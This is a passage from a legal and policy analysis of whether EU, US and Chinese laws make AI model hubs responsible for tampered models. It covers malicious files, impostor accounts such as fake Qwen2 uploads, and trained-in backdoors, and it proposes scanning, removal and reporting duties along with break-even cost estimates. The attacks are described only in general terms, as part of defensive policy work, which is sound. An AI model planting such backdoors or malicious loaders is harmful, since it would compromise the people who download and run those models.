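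- Original training: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- A third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Planting the backdoor: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The attacker is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000. The threshold spares honest hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but it does not measure how dangerous a change is.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, distributors will have to check for the CE mark, hold back products they have reason to think don't comply, and tell the manufacturer about any vulnerability they learn of. They face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Manufacturers face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5%, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*.

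The law deals with repositories in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but creates no duties. According to the text in Prighter's *Recital 20*, hosting software on an open repository does not in itself make it available on the market, but a host is a distributor if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. An earlier draft, quoted in GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023), stated that most package managers and code hosting platforms should not count as distributors. Under the final version, each host's status instead depends on what it does.

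Hugging Face sells subscriptions, storage and computing time, and its free repositories attract customers for all three. The draft that GitHub quoted treated a similar arrangement, a platform through which a software maker earns money from other services, as a sign of commercial activity, but that passage was about makers, not hosts. If selling something else on the same site were enough to make a host a distributor, the recital would protect very few large repositories, since companies run most of them. Hosting an ordinary free repository is therefore probably not distribution, but no court has settled the point.

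Even if a hub were a distributor, its duties would not cover most of the uploads that matter here. According to the European Commission, open-source software falls under the Act only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's fine-tune doesn't need a CE mark. The hub would check the paperwork of established companies, while accounts like Mir2k's continued to upload files that the Act was not designed to cover.

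It is also unclear whether weights are software. The Act defines software as computer code. That definition clearly covers a repository's Python files, but a safetensors file contains no code.

A hub takes on more responsibility when it changes what it distributes. According to Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, a distributor supplies a product "without affecting its properties", but compressing a model changes them. The European Union's consolidated text (2024) counts as a manufacturer anyone who develops a product and markets it under their own name, even for free. A hub that published its own compressed versions of models as part of its business could therefore have a manufacturer's duties for them.

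The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to particular open-source products meant for commercial use. BCLP notes that this support can include hosting source code. The Linux Foundation's work on safetensors seems to fit, but a hub that stores 3 million models uploaded by other people doesn't support each of them in this sense. According to Eclipse Foundation's *Cyber Resilience Act*, stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities, and report vulnerabilities and incidents to the extent that they are involved in development. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules.

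The reporting duty is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. This could apply to Hugging Face's loading software if the company supplies it commercially. But neither the fake Qwen2 models nor the Mir2k templates would clearly have required a report. The fake models didn't exploit a flaw, because `trust_remote_code` worked as designed, and the templates relied on users copying a command.

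### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage. Suppose a woman in Lyon downloads a chatbot, and a program hidden in it destroys her family photographs and steals €3,000 from her bank account. She could claim for the photographs, because the directive covers the destruction of private data, but not for the money, which is a purely financial loss. A company whose servers were hijacked to mine cryptocurrency couldn't claim at all, because the directive compensates only individuals. Most of the harm in the recorded attacks was theft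 of passwords or computing power, which the directive hardly covers.

She would then have to find someone to sue. If the uploader is anonymous and she can't identify a business in the EU that is responsible for the product, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable. A hub that had only an email address for the uploader could therefore be liable if a court considered it a distributor.

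If the hub is just an online platform, the same rule applies more narrowly. Consumers must be able to make contracts with traders through the platform, and its pages must lead an average consumer to think that the platform itself, or a trader under its control, supplies the product. Hugging Face shows the uploader's name at the top of each repository, so it would have a good defence.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion protects an honest hobbyist whose model turns out to have a dangerous flaw. The woman in Lyon could argue that it shouldn't protect an attacker, because a concealed trojan isn't meaningfully open source. She might be right, but winning that argument wouldn't help her find the attacker or show that the hub was a distributor.

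Her claim would be much stronger if she had bought a product from a company that had built the tampered model into it. The company can be liable for a defective component even if it was free software that the directive otherwise excludes. The directive therefore gives businesses that use open models a stronger reason to check them than it gives the hub.

Any other claim depends on national law, which usually requires proof of carelessness. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many companies contribute to one AI product.

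### When a hub charges money or runs the model

Selling extra storage to an uploader probably doesn't make a hub a distributor, because the uploader is paying only for space. But if a hub charged for model downloads and kept a share of the revenue, it would be hard to deny that it was supplying the software commercially, and its customers would more clearly be contracting with traders through the site.

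Running a model for users can make the hub more than a distributor. When Hugging Face rents out machines on which customers run a model they chose, it resembles a data centre. But if a hub offers a chatbot under its own name, it is probably the provider of an AI system under the AI Act, even if someone else trained the model. It could also be a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, which covers software that people use over the internet as well as software they download. The Cyber Resilience Act matters less here, because another EU law, NIS2, covers the security of cloud services.

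A hub therefore has a stronger legal reason to test the few hundred models it runs than the millions it only stores.

### Amazon and the American courts

Most U.S. states hold the seller of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. Courts have disagreed about whether Amazon counts as the seller of goods that other businesses offer on its site.

In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), Heather Oberdorf sued after a dog collar broke and the leash sprang back, blinding her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the business that had sold the collar. A federal appeals court held that Amazon counted as the seller under Pennsylvania law, but the full court set the ruling aside to reconsider the case, and the parties settled before it decided.

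California's courts went further. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a laptop battery from a Hong Kong business caught fire and badly burned Angela Bolger. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it in an Amazon box, and the court held that Amazon could be strictly liable. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), the seller had shipped a hoverboard directly to the customer, but another California court let the claim proceed because Amazon had controlled so much of the sale. The supreme courts of Ohio and Texas ruled in Amazon's favour in similar disputes. The Texas court reasoned that a seller must have owned the product at some point.

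Some of these arguments could succeed against a hub, because it stores the files, delivers them, decides who may upload, and may be the only party a victim can find. But the California courts wanted to put the cost of harm on a business that profits from each sale, could press its suppliers to make safer goods, and could spread the cost through its prices. A hub usually takes no payment for a download, never owns the model, and has little influence over an anonymous uploader.

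Even in California, a victim would face two further obstacles. Product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost cryptocurrency would need another kind of claim. Courts have also traditionally limited product liability to physical goods, although this is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed on the basis that the app was a product.

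### California's AB 853

From 1 January 2027, a California law will explicitly regulate model hubs, which it calls "GenAI hosting platforms" (AGORA, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, 2025). It defines these as websites or applications that make the source code or weights of a generative AI system available for download by a California resident, whether or not anyone pays. The definition has no minimum number of users, so it covers a volunteer-run hub as well as Hugging Face.

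These platforms must not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't place the disclosures required elsewhere in the law. LexBlog explains that the system must let users include a visible notice that AI made the content, and must also put a hidden marker in it.

The law doesn't define "knowingly" or require hubs to inspect uploads. A hub that ignores a detailed report is clearly at risk, while one that has never examined a model can plausibly deny knowing it was compromised. This keeps the duty affordable for small hubs but gives all hubs a reason not to inspect models.

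The range of models the duty covers is less clear. The disclosure rules apply to images, video and audio, and bind only a "covered provider", whose system has more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users, according to Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*. The ban on hosting isn't expressly limited in either way. Read literally, it could make hubs remove thousands of hobbyists' image models, and even chatbots that produce only text. A court might read it as covering only systems whose makers already have to provide disclosures, which would leave hubs with very little to do.

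The rule also fits downloadable weights badly. For open image models, a separate step in the accompanying code often adds the marker, and anyone who downloads the code can delete that step.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For large AI developers, each day counts as a new violation, so 30 days would cost $150,000, but that daily rule doesn't apply to hosting platforms. The law doesn't specify whether a hub's violations are counted by model or by download.

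AB 853 wouldn't have stopped any of the recorded attacks, because an image model can mark its pictures correctly and still install a trojan. But a legislature could use the same structure for tampered models, with a clearer definition of knowledge and a duty to act on reports.

### The bills in Congress

Three bills on the most advanced AI models are before Congress or in draft, and none appears to give hubs any duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to assess developers, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Office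 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and it is still a discussion draft.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes what hubs do without regulating them. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, as hubs do. But the duties to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor apply only to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development within three years. The bill counts unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", but makes the developer responsible for planning how to respond.

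The House referred this version to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. In September, senators were discussing a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Their draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its wording, such a law could end AB 853's duty on hubs without replacing it. Hashim and colleagues note that the other three bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

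### China's rule for download services

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, comes closer to addressing tampered models. It forbids anyone to supply software that installs malicious programs. If an "application software download service" knows that a user has broken this rule, it must stop serving that user, remove the software, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum fine for the gravest breaches to 10 million yuan.

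ModelScope, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, probably counts as a download service when a repository contains Python code. It could argue that bare weights aren't application software, but the same duty covers services that distribute electronic information, and ModelScope would find it harder to deny being one. It was therefore probably legally required to delete the fake Qwen2 accounts once Pluto Security had reported them. The law would also have required it to keep the evidence and inform the authorities, which EU hosting law doesn't generally require for malware.

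Chinese law also requires download services to carry out "security management", a phrase broad enough that a regulator could demand scanning. China has no equivalent of the EU's ban on general monitoring. Even so, ModelScope had not documented any scanning by October 2025.

Under the Cybersecurity Law, services that let users publish information must also collect those users' real identities. This could help the police trace an attacker, but it didn't keep the Qwen2 campaign off ModelScope, and requiring it of other hubs would end the pseudonymous publishing they allow.

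| Law or proposal | Does it reach hubs? | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not for storing weights; possibly for complete high-risk applications | Check the CE mark and documents, and withhold systems that don't comply | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Only if the hub supplies software commercially or makes its own | Check products as a distributor; report exploited flaws as a manufacturer | 11 December 2027; reporting since 11 September 2026 |
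| EU Product Liability Directive | Rarely for free uploads; more likely for paid downloads or the hub's own services | Compensate individuals for injury, property damage and lost private data | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| US state product liability | Unlikely for free downloads; varies by state | Compensate for injury and property damage | In force |
| California AB 853 | Yes, by name | Don't knowingly offer generative AI systems without the required disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
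| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Apparently not | Duties fall on developers | Not enacted |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Probably | Stop serving users known to spread malware, remove it, keep records and report it | 1 June 2017 |

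## Which duties to impose, on which hubs

### Making a third party police wrongdoing

An accountant who signs off a client's false accounts hasn't stolen anything, but could have stopped the fraud by refusing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such people liable for wrongs that they neither committed nor mainly profited from. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions that Kraakman set for making a "gatekeeper" liable:

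1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason to stop it voluntarily.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent third parties. On a model hub, those parties are honest uploaders whose models a scanner flags and users who can no longer download those models.

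A gatekeeper can act as a bouncer, who turns people away on simple grounds; a whistleblower, who alerts the authorities; or a chaperone, who watches over a client through a long relationship. A hub can play the first two roles, but it can hardly chaperone a new account.

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, applied similar reasoning to computer viruses. They compare the problem to a delivery driver who injures someone. If victims can find the driver and the driver can pay, the law doesn't need to make the employer liable, because the driver and employer can divide the risk in their contract. If the driver can't pay, an employer who isn't liable has too little reason to test drivers for alcohol. People who write viruses are hard to find and could rarely pay for the damage, so Lichtman and Posner wanted internet providers to share responsibility.

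They relied mainly on the providers' control. A provider could notice suspicious traffic, for example, or cut off customers whose virus protection was out of date. A hub arguably has more control, because it stores the file and can examine it before anyone downloads it.

Critics feared that liable providers would drop any customer who seemed risky. Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, argued that a provider would block too much of the activity it polices because it doesn't capture that activity's full value. Lichtman and Posner replied that restaurants also benefit their neighbours, but nobody suggests exempting them from health inspections. If a useful service needs support, they would rather subsidise it than excuse it from taking care. Their reply is weaker for hubs. An internet provider can raise its prices, but a hub usually charges neither the uploader nor the downloader, and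 no government has offered it a subsidy.

Users can also take precautions, and economists of law generally want each precaution to be taken by whoever can do so at the lowest cost. Lichtman and Posner would let courts divide the loss. Suppose a hub ignores a clear report for a week, and a user who enabled `trust_remote_code` for an unknown account then loses $10,000. A court that put 70% of the fault on the hub would award the user $7,000, giving both a reason to be more careful.

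### Malicious files, impostors and backdoors under Kraakman's conditions

| Condition | Malicious files | Impostors | Trained-in backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties don't deter the uploader | Yes | Yes | Yes, and victims may never notice |
| Hubs have too little reason to act | Partly: Hugging Face scans, but other hubs document little | Yes: a convincing fake attracts visitors until someone complains | Yes: users can't tell whether a hub has tested well |
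| Hubs can stop it reliably | Often, if the harmful code is in the file | Usually, for copied names and pages | No |
| Detection has a reasonable cost | Yes for scanning; less clearly for reviewing alarms | Yes | Only for popular models |

A duty to block impostor accounts fits the conditions best, although scanning gets more attention. A hub controls its own account names, so it can refuse a misleading one without examining any code. An attacker can choose another name, but loses the trust that the misleading one would have brought.

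Hubs could reasonably have a duty to run competent checks for malicious files. A duty to catch every one would be unreasonable, because attackers can hide code from a scanner or keep it on an outside server.

Backdoors fail the third condition because no available test finds them reliably. Making a hub pay for every backdoor it misses would punish it for something it often can't prevent. The law could still require some tests, because they can find the cruder backdoors in models that many people use.

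### A break-even example

Whether a check's cost is reasonable depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose a hub scans 100,000 new uploads and has a person review every alarm. The scan time, attack rate and detection rate below come from Ali and Case's tests of ModelShield, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | 17.8 seconds per model, at $1 an hour | About $500 |
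| Review of false alarms | 1% of uploads, half an hour each at $80 an hour | $40,000 |
| Real attacks | 2 in 100,000 uploads | 2 attacks |
| Detection | Five in eight | 1.25 attacks stopped on average |
| Loss per attack | 50 victims who lose $500 each | $25,000 |

The checks cost $40,500 and prevent 1.25 × $25,000 = $31,250 of harm, so they cost $9,250 more than they save. They would break even at 40,500 ÷ (1.25 × 500) ≈ 65 victims per attack.

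| Changed assumption | Victims per attack needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Machine time costs $10 an hour | 72 |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 7 |
| False alarm rate of 5.6% | 359 |
| 10 attacks in 100,000 uploads | 13 |
| Loss of $50 per victim | 648 |
| Loss of $5,000 per victim | 6 |

Machine time hardly affects the result. The false alarm rate affects it a lot, but a hub can measure that rate and choose a better scanner. The number of victims matters most, because it varies most and nobody knows it. One of the attacks that Ali and Case found had 108 downloads in three days, while the fake Privacy Filter had more than 200,000 in total. If 1% of those 200,000 downloads each led to a $500 loss, the total would be $1 million. Stopping that attack would pay for checking about 2.5 million uploads.

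A hub can make checks more likely to pay for themselves by limiting human review to popular models. Suppose the hub puts an automatic warning on every flagged model, but a person reviews a flagged model only once it reaches 100 downloads, and one in 20 does. The hub then has 50 false alarms to review instead of 1,000, and its costs fall to $2,500. The checks pay for themselves if each detected attack would have had four more victims after the review. The first 100 downloaders get only the automatic warning, but an attacker who inflates the download count also triggers the review sooner.

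The calculation differs for backdoor tests because each alarm takes longer to investigate. If 2.2% of clean models cause false alarms, as in Bulut's experiment, and each alarm takes $2,000 of a specialist's time, testing costs an average of $44 per model. If a backdoor costs each user $50, testing models with 10,000 users would pay for itself by finding one backdoor in about 11,000 models. For models with ten users, the tests would have to find one in 11, which is highly implausible. Whether testing popular models is worth the money depends on how common backdoors are, and nobody has a good estimate.

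### What hubs would do under four legal designs

In all of these examples the hub pays for the checks and other people get most of the benefit. If lawmakers add no duty, a hub will do what it must to keep its reputation and its paying customers. At Hugging Face that already includes scanning every file. But users can't reward a hub for finding backdoors they would never have noticed, and some victims aren't users. If a clinic runs a tampered model and loses its patients' records, the patients can't punish the hub by going elsewhere. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that such gaps in platforms' incentives, together with automated monitoring, undermine the economic case for broad immunity. They also point out that economists' models of platform liability have not yet emphasised lawmakers' main worry, that liability discourages innovation.

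A second design is a safe harbour that protects a hub only if it follows stated security practices. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, proposes a looser version for the United States, in which Section 230 would protect a platform only if it took reasonable steps against users' illegal conduct. Procedural limits would keep out weak lawsuits. A fixed list of practices is easier for a small hub to follow, but it gives hubs little reason to do more than the list requires. A list written in 2024 might have required pickle scans but omitted checks of chat templates. A regulator would need to update the list regularly and plant harmless test files to see whether hubs' scanners worked.

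Under negligence, a hub pays if it took less care than a reasonable hub would have. Courts can weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented, much as in the break-even example. There, a hub could reasonably decline to review every alarm if each attack had 50 victims, but not if it had 100. The negligence standard can adapt to new attacks without a new list of duties. But the hub doesn't know in advance which figures a court will accept, and the court will judge its precautions after an attack has succeeded. The hub's safest course is to remove any doubtful model when someone complains, since few uploaders of free models would sue over a removal.

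A negligence rule can also discourage a hub from looking for problems. Zittrain recounts two 1990s American cases about defamatory posts. CompuServe escaped liability because the court wrongly believed it couldn't screen what users uploaded. Because Prodigy did screen posts, the court held it to a publisher's stricter standard. To avoid this, the law should protect voluntary checks, and courts should follow Lichtman and Posner's advice to be sceptical of companies that deliberately avoid learning about problems.

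Strict liability makes the hub pay for the harm tampered models cause, however careful it was. In the example, a hub that checked nothing would owe an average of $50,000 per 100,000 uploads, or 50 cents each. It would rather pay that than spend $40,500 on checks that save only $31,250, so strict liability wouldn't necessarily produce more scanning than a negligence rule would. Strict liability would compensate more victims, but it would also give the hub a reason to stop accepting uploads from strangers, who bring risk and hardly any income. A single attack with 2,000 victims would cost the hub $1 million, which could bankrupt a small hub and leave most of those victims unpaid.

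For malicious files and impostors, a conditional safe harbour seems the best of the four, provided that a hub loses protection when it ignores a specific report its staff could have checked. For backdoors, the list should require tests of popular models but not a particular result.

### The duties one by one

Lawmakers also have to decide which hubs to cover, and downloads are a better guide than the number of employees. Gorwa and Veale report that Civitai had fewer than ten employees in 2023 but an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month. Collecting download counts is feasible, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* assembled weekly figures for 851,000 Hugging Face models, covering 2.2 billion downloads. Regulators would still have to watch for inflated numbers.

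In the table, a dominant hub is one on the scale of Hugging Face, and a mirror is a service that copies another hub's models instead of accepting uploads.

| Duty | Dominant hub | Small hub | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Every upload | Every upload, unless it accepts only data-only weights and no custom code | Only files that the source hasn't scanned |
| Rescanning | After every change, and popular models when scanners improve | After every change | Compare hashes with the source |
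| Safer formats | For new language models, with exceptions | An alternative to full scanning | No separate duty |
| Publisher verification | For accounts that claim to represent an organisation | Review complaints and never reissue a deleted name | Show the original publisher |
| Signing | Check and display signatures | Display signatures | Pass signatures on unchanged |
| Removal deadline | Quarantine within 24 hours of a checkable report | Within three days | Within 24 hours of the source's removal |
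| Notifying downloaders | Logged-in users and a public list | A public notice | Repeat the source's notice |
| Incident reports | To the authorities and the public | A short report on confirmed attacks | Report any altered copies |

Scanning 1,000 uploads a month would cost a small hub about $5 in machine time, and at a 1% false alarm rate a volunteer would spend about five hours a month on reviews. A stronger objection to requiring scans is that the volunteer may not know how to judge an alarm. Small hubs could rely on shared scan results, such as VirusTotal's, and ask for outside help with difficult files. A mirror gains little from repeating a scan if its copy has the same hash as the file already scanned.

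Rescanning is the easiest duty to justify, because otherwise an attacker can upload a clean file and replace it the next day. Rescanning all of Hugging Face would take roughly 16,000 machine-hours, or $16,000 at the example's price of $1 per machine-hour, but each new detection rule could produce thousands of false alarms. It makes sense to require such rescans only for popular models.

A small hub may find it cheaper to accept only safer formats than to inspect pickles and Python files, so the law should let it do either. A dominant hub has less freedom to refuse those files, because researchers with unusual models may have no comparable hub to use. Mirrors shouldn't convert files to safer formats, since that changes the hashes and breaks the publisher's signature.

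**Publisher verification.** Open-source advocates have their strongest case against this duty, because checking every publisher's identity would exclude respected pseudonymous developers. Checking only accounts that claim to represent an organisation meets most of that objection and still addresses the most damaging impersonations. Even this would take a lot of staff time at a small hub, so small hubs could act on complaints instead.

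Hubs should be required to support signing, but hobbyists should not have to sign their models, because that would mostly produce signatures that nobody checks. Signatures are most useful on mirrors, where users need to know whether the copy matches the original.

**Removal deadlines.** Rustad and Koenig's *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (2005) proposed a limited duty of care for internet providers to remove or block ongoing wrongs. A deadline makes such a duty enforceable, but it can also lead a hub to remove models without examining them. Gorwa and Veale suggest standard "evidence packs" that specify what people reporting a model should submit. If a backdoor claim takes longer to test than the deadline allows, the hub could disable one-click deployment and automated downloads in the meantime but still let researchers download the files manually.

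**Notifying downloaders.** People who have already downloaded a tampered model need the warning most, but reaching all of them would require tracking everyone who downloads, which would invade their privacy too much. A hub can notify users who were logged in and publish the file's hash so that everyone else can check their copies. A small hub shouldn't have to build a tracking system to do more than that.

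**Incident reports.** A prompt report lets other hubs block the same file. Companies may fear that a report will help victims sue them, and Lichtman and Posner acknowledge that liability can encourage a company to keep fewer records. They suggest treating inadequate record-keeping as a breach in itself. A small hub could meet the reporting duty with a one-page form that gives the file's hash, the dates and the number of downloads.

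These proposals would require less of hubs than some security researchers want. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, want loading software to require explicit approval before it opens a flagged model. That default would also protect people who download from small hubs and mirrors, so lawmakers should consider a duty on the makers of widely used loading software. Voluntary guidance from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, likewise divides safeguards for open models among developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and others.

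Gorwa and Veale likewise think hubs shouldn't try to analyse every model for every harm by themselves. They want outside experts to share the work and a wider system of appeals to correct mistakes. That would need funding, especially for small hubs, and a subsidy would also answer part of Hamdani's objection.

### Whether uploads would move elsewhere

Strict duties could drive uploads to less careful hubs or to file sharing. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer model marketplace designed to resist moderation, and note that people put Meta's first LLaMA model on BitTorrent soon after the company restricted it to researchers. AI-Radar describes a newer network, Noema Atlas, which transfers weights directly between users' machines. Its developers worry that a government could order a central hub to restrict certain models, such as Chinese ones. In a discussion of the Nvidia deal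 on Hugging Face, one user was looking for alternatives and another was building a registry that supports torrents.

Displacement to other sites is a stronger objection to banning openly modified models than to checking for tampered ones, because people who want an uncensored model will follow it elsewhere. Users don't seek out trojans, so an attacker who moves to a hub with a hundredth of the users loses about 99% of the potential victims. Lichtman and Posner similarly argued that although criminals could use internet providers in the least regulated country, domestic providers could still limit the harm their own customers suffered.

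The greater danger is that honest users leave because of identity checks or constant false alarms. They would then download models from networks where nobody scans files or can remove them. Lawmakers should therefore be most cautious about duties that inconvenience everyone, such as compulsory accounts, and less worried about checks that honest uploaders rarely notice.

If file sharing replaced hubs, governments might turn to the programmers who write the software that loads models. Zittrain warned in 2006 that authorities might ask programmers to make software that they could recall or modify after installation. A shared blocklist for models would be a mild version of that power.

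### When the hub's owner also publishes models

A security duty gives a hub power over its owner's competitors. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reported mounting concerns about neutrality even before Nvidia confirmed the deal. According to Stan, the US Justice Department is now asking whether Nvidia could use the hub to hurt rivals. Stan also reports that Nvidia is discussing buying Reflection AI, another maker of open models, or increasing its investment in it. Google is in a similar position because it owns Kaggle and publishes its Gemma models there.

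A biased hub could disadvantage a rival's model without banning it. It could hold the model for review on release day, label it "suspicious" because of a weak alarm, or rank it below models with a badge that the hub owner's models receive automatically. It could also be slow to investigate complaints about the owner's models. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish any of this from ordinary caution or delay.

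Clear legal duties would leave a hub less discretion to favor its owner's models. The hub should apply the same deadlines and tests to those models as to everyone else's, and publish separate figures for the two groups, including the share of models it flags, the median review time and the share of decisions it reverses. If rivals' models waited six hours for review and the owner's waited ten minutes, the hub would have to explain why. Outside specialists should test the owner's most popular models and hear appeals from competitors.

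The rules could also favour the owner, because a large hub can help write a list of required practices that its own tools already satisfy, while smaller hubs would have to buy tools to comply. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by specifying results or open standards, such as the OpenSSF signing format, and by letting a hub use any scanner that catches enough of the planted test files.
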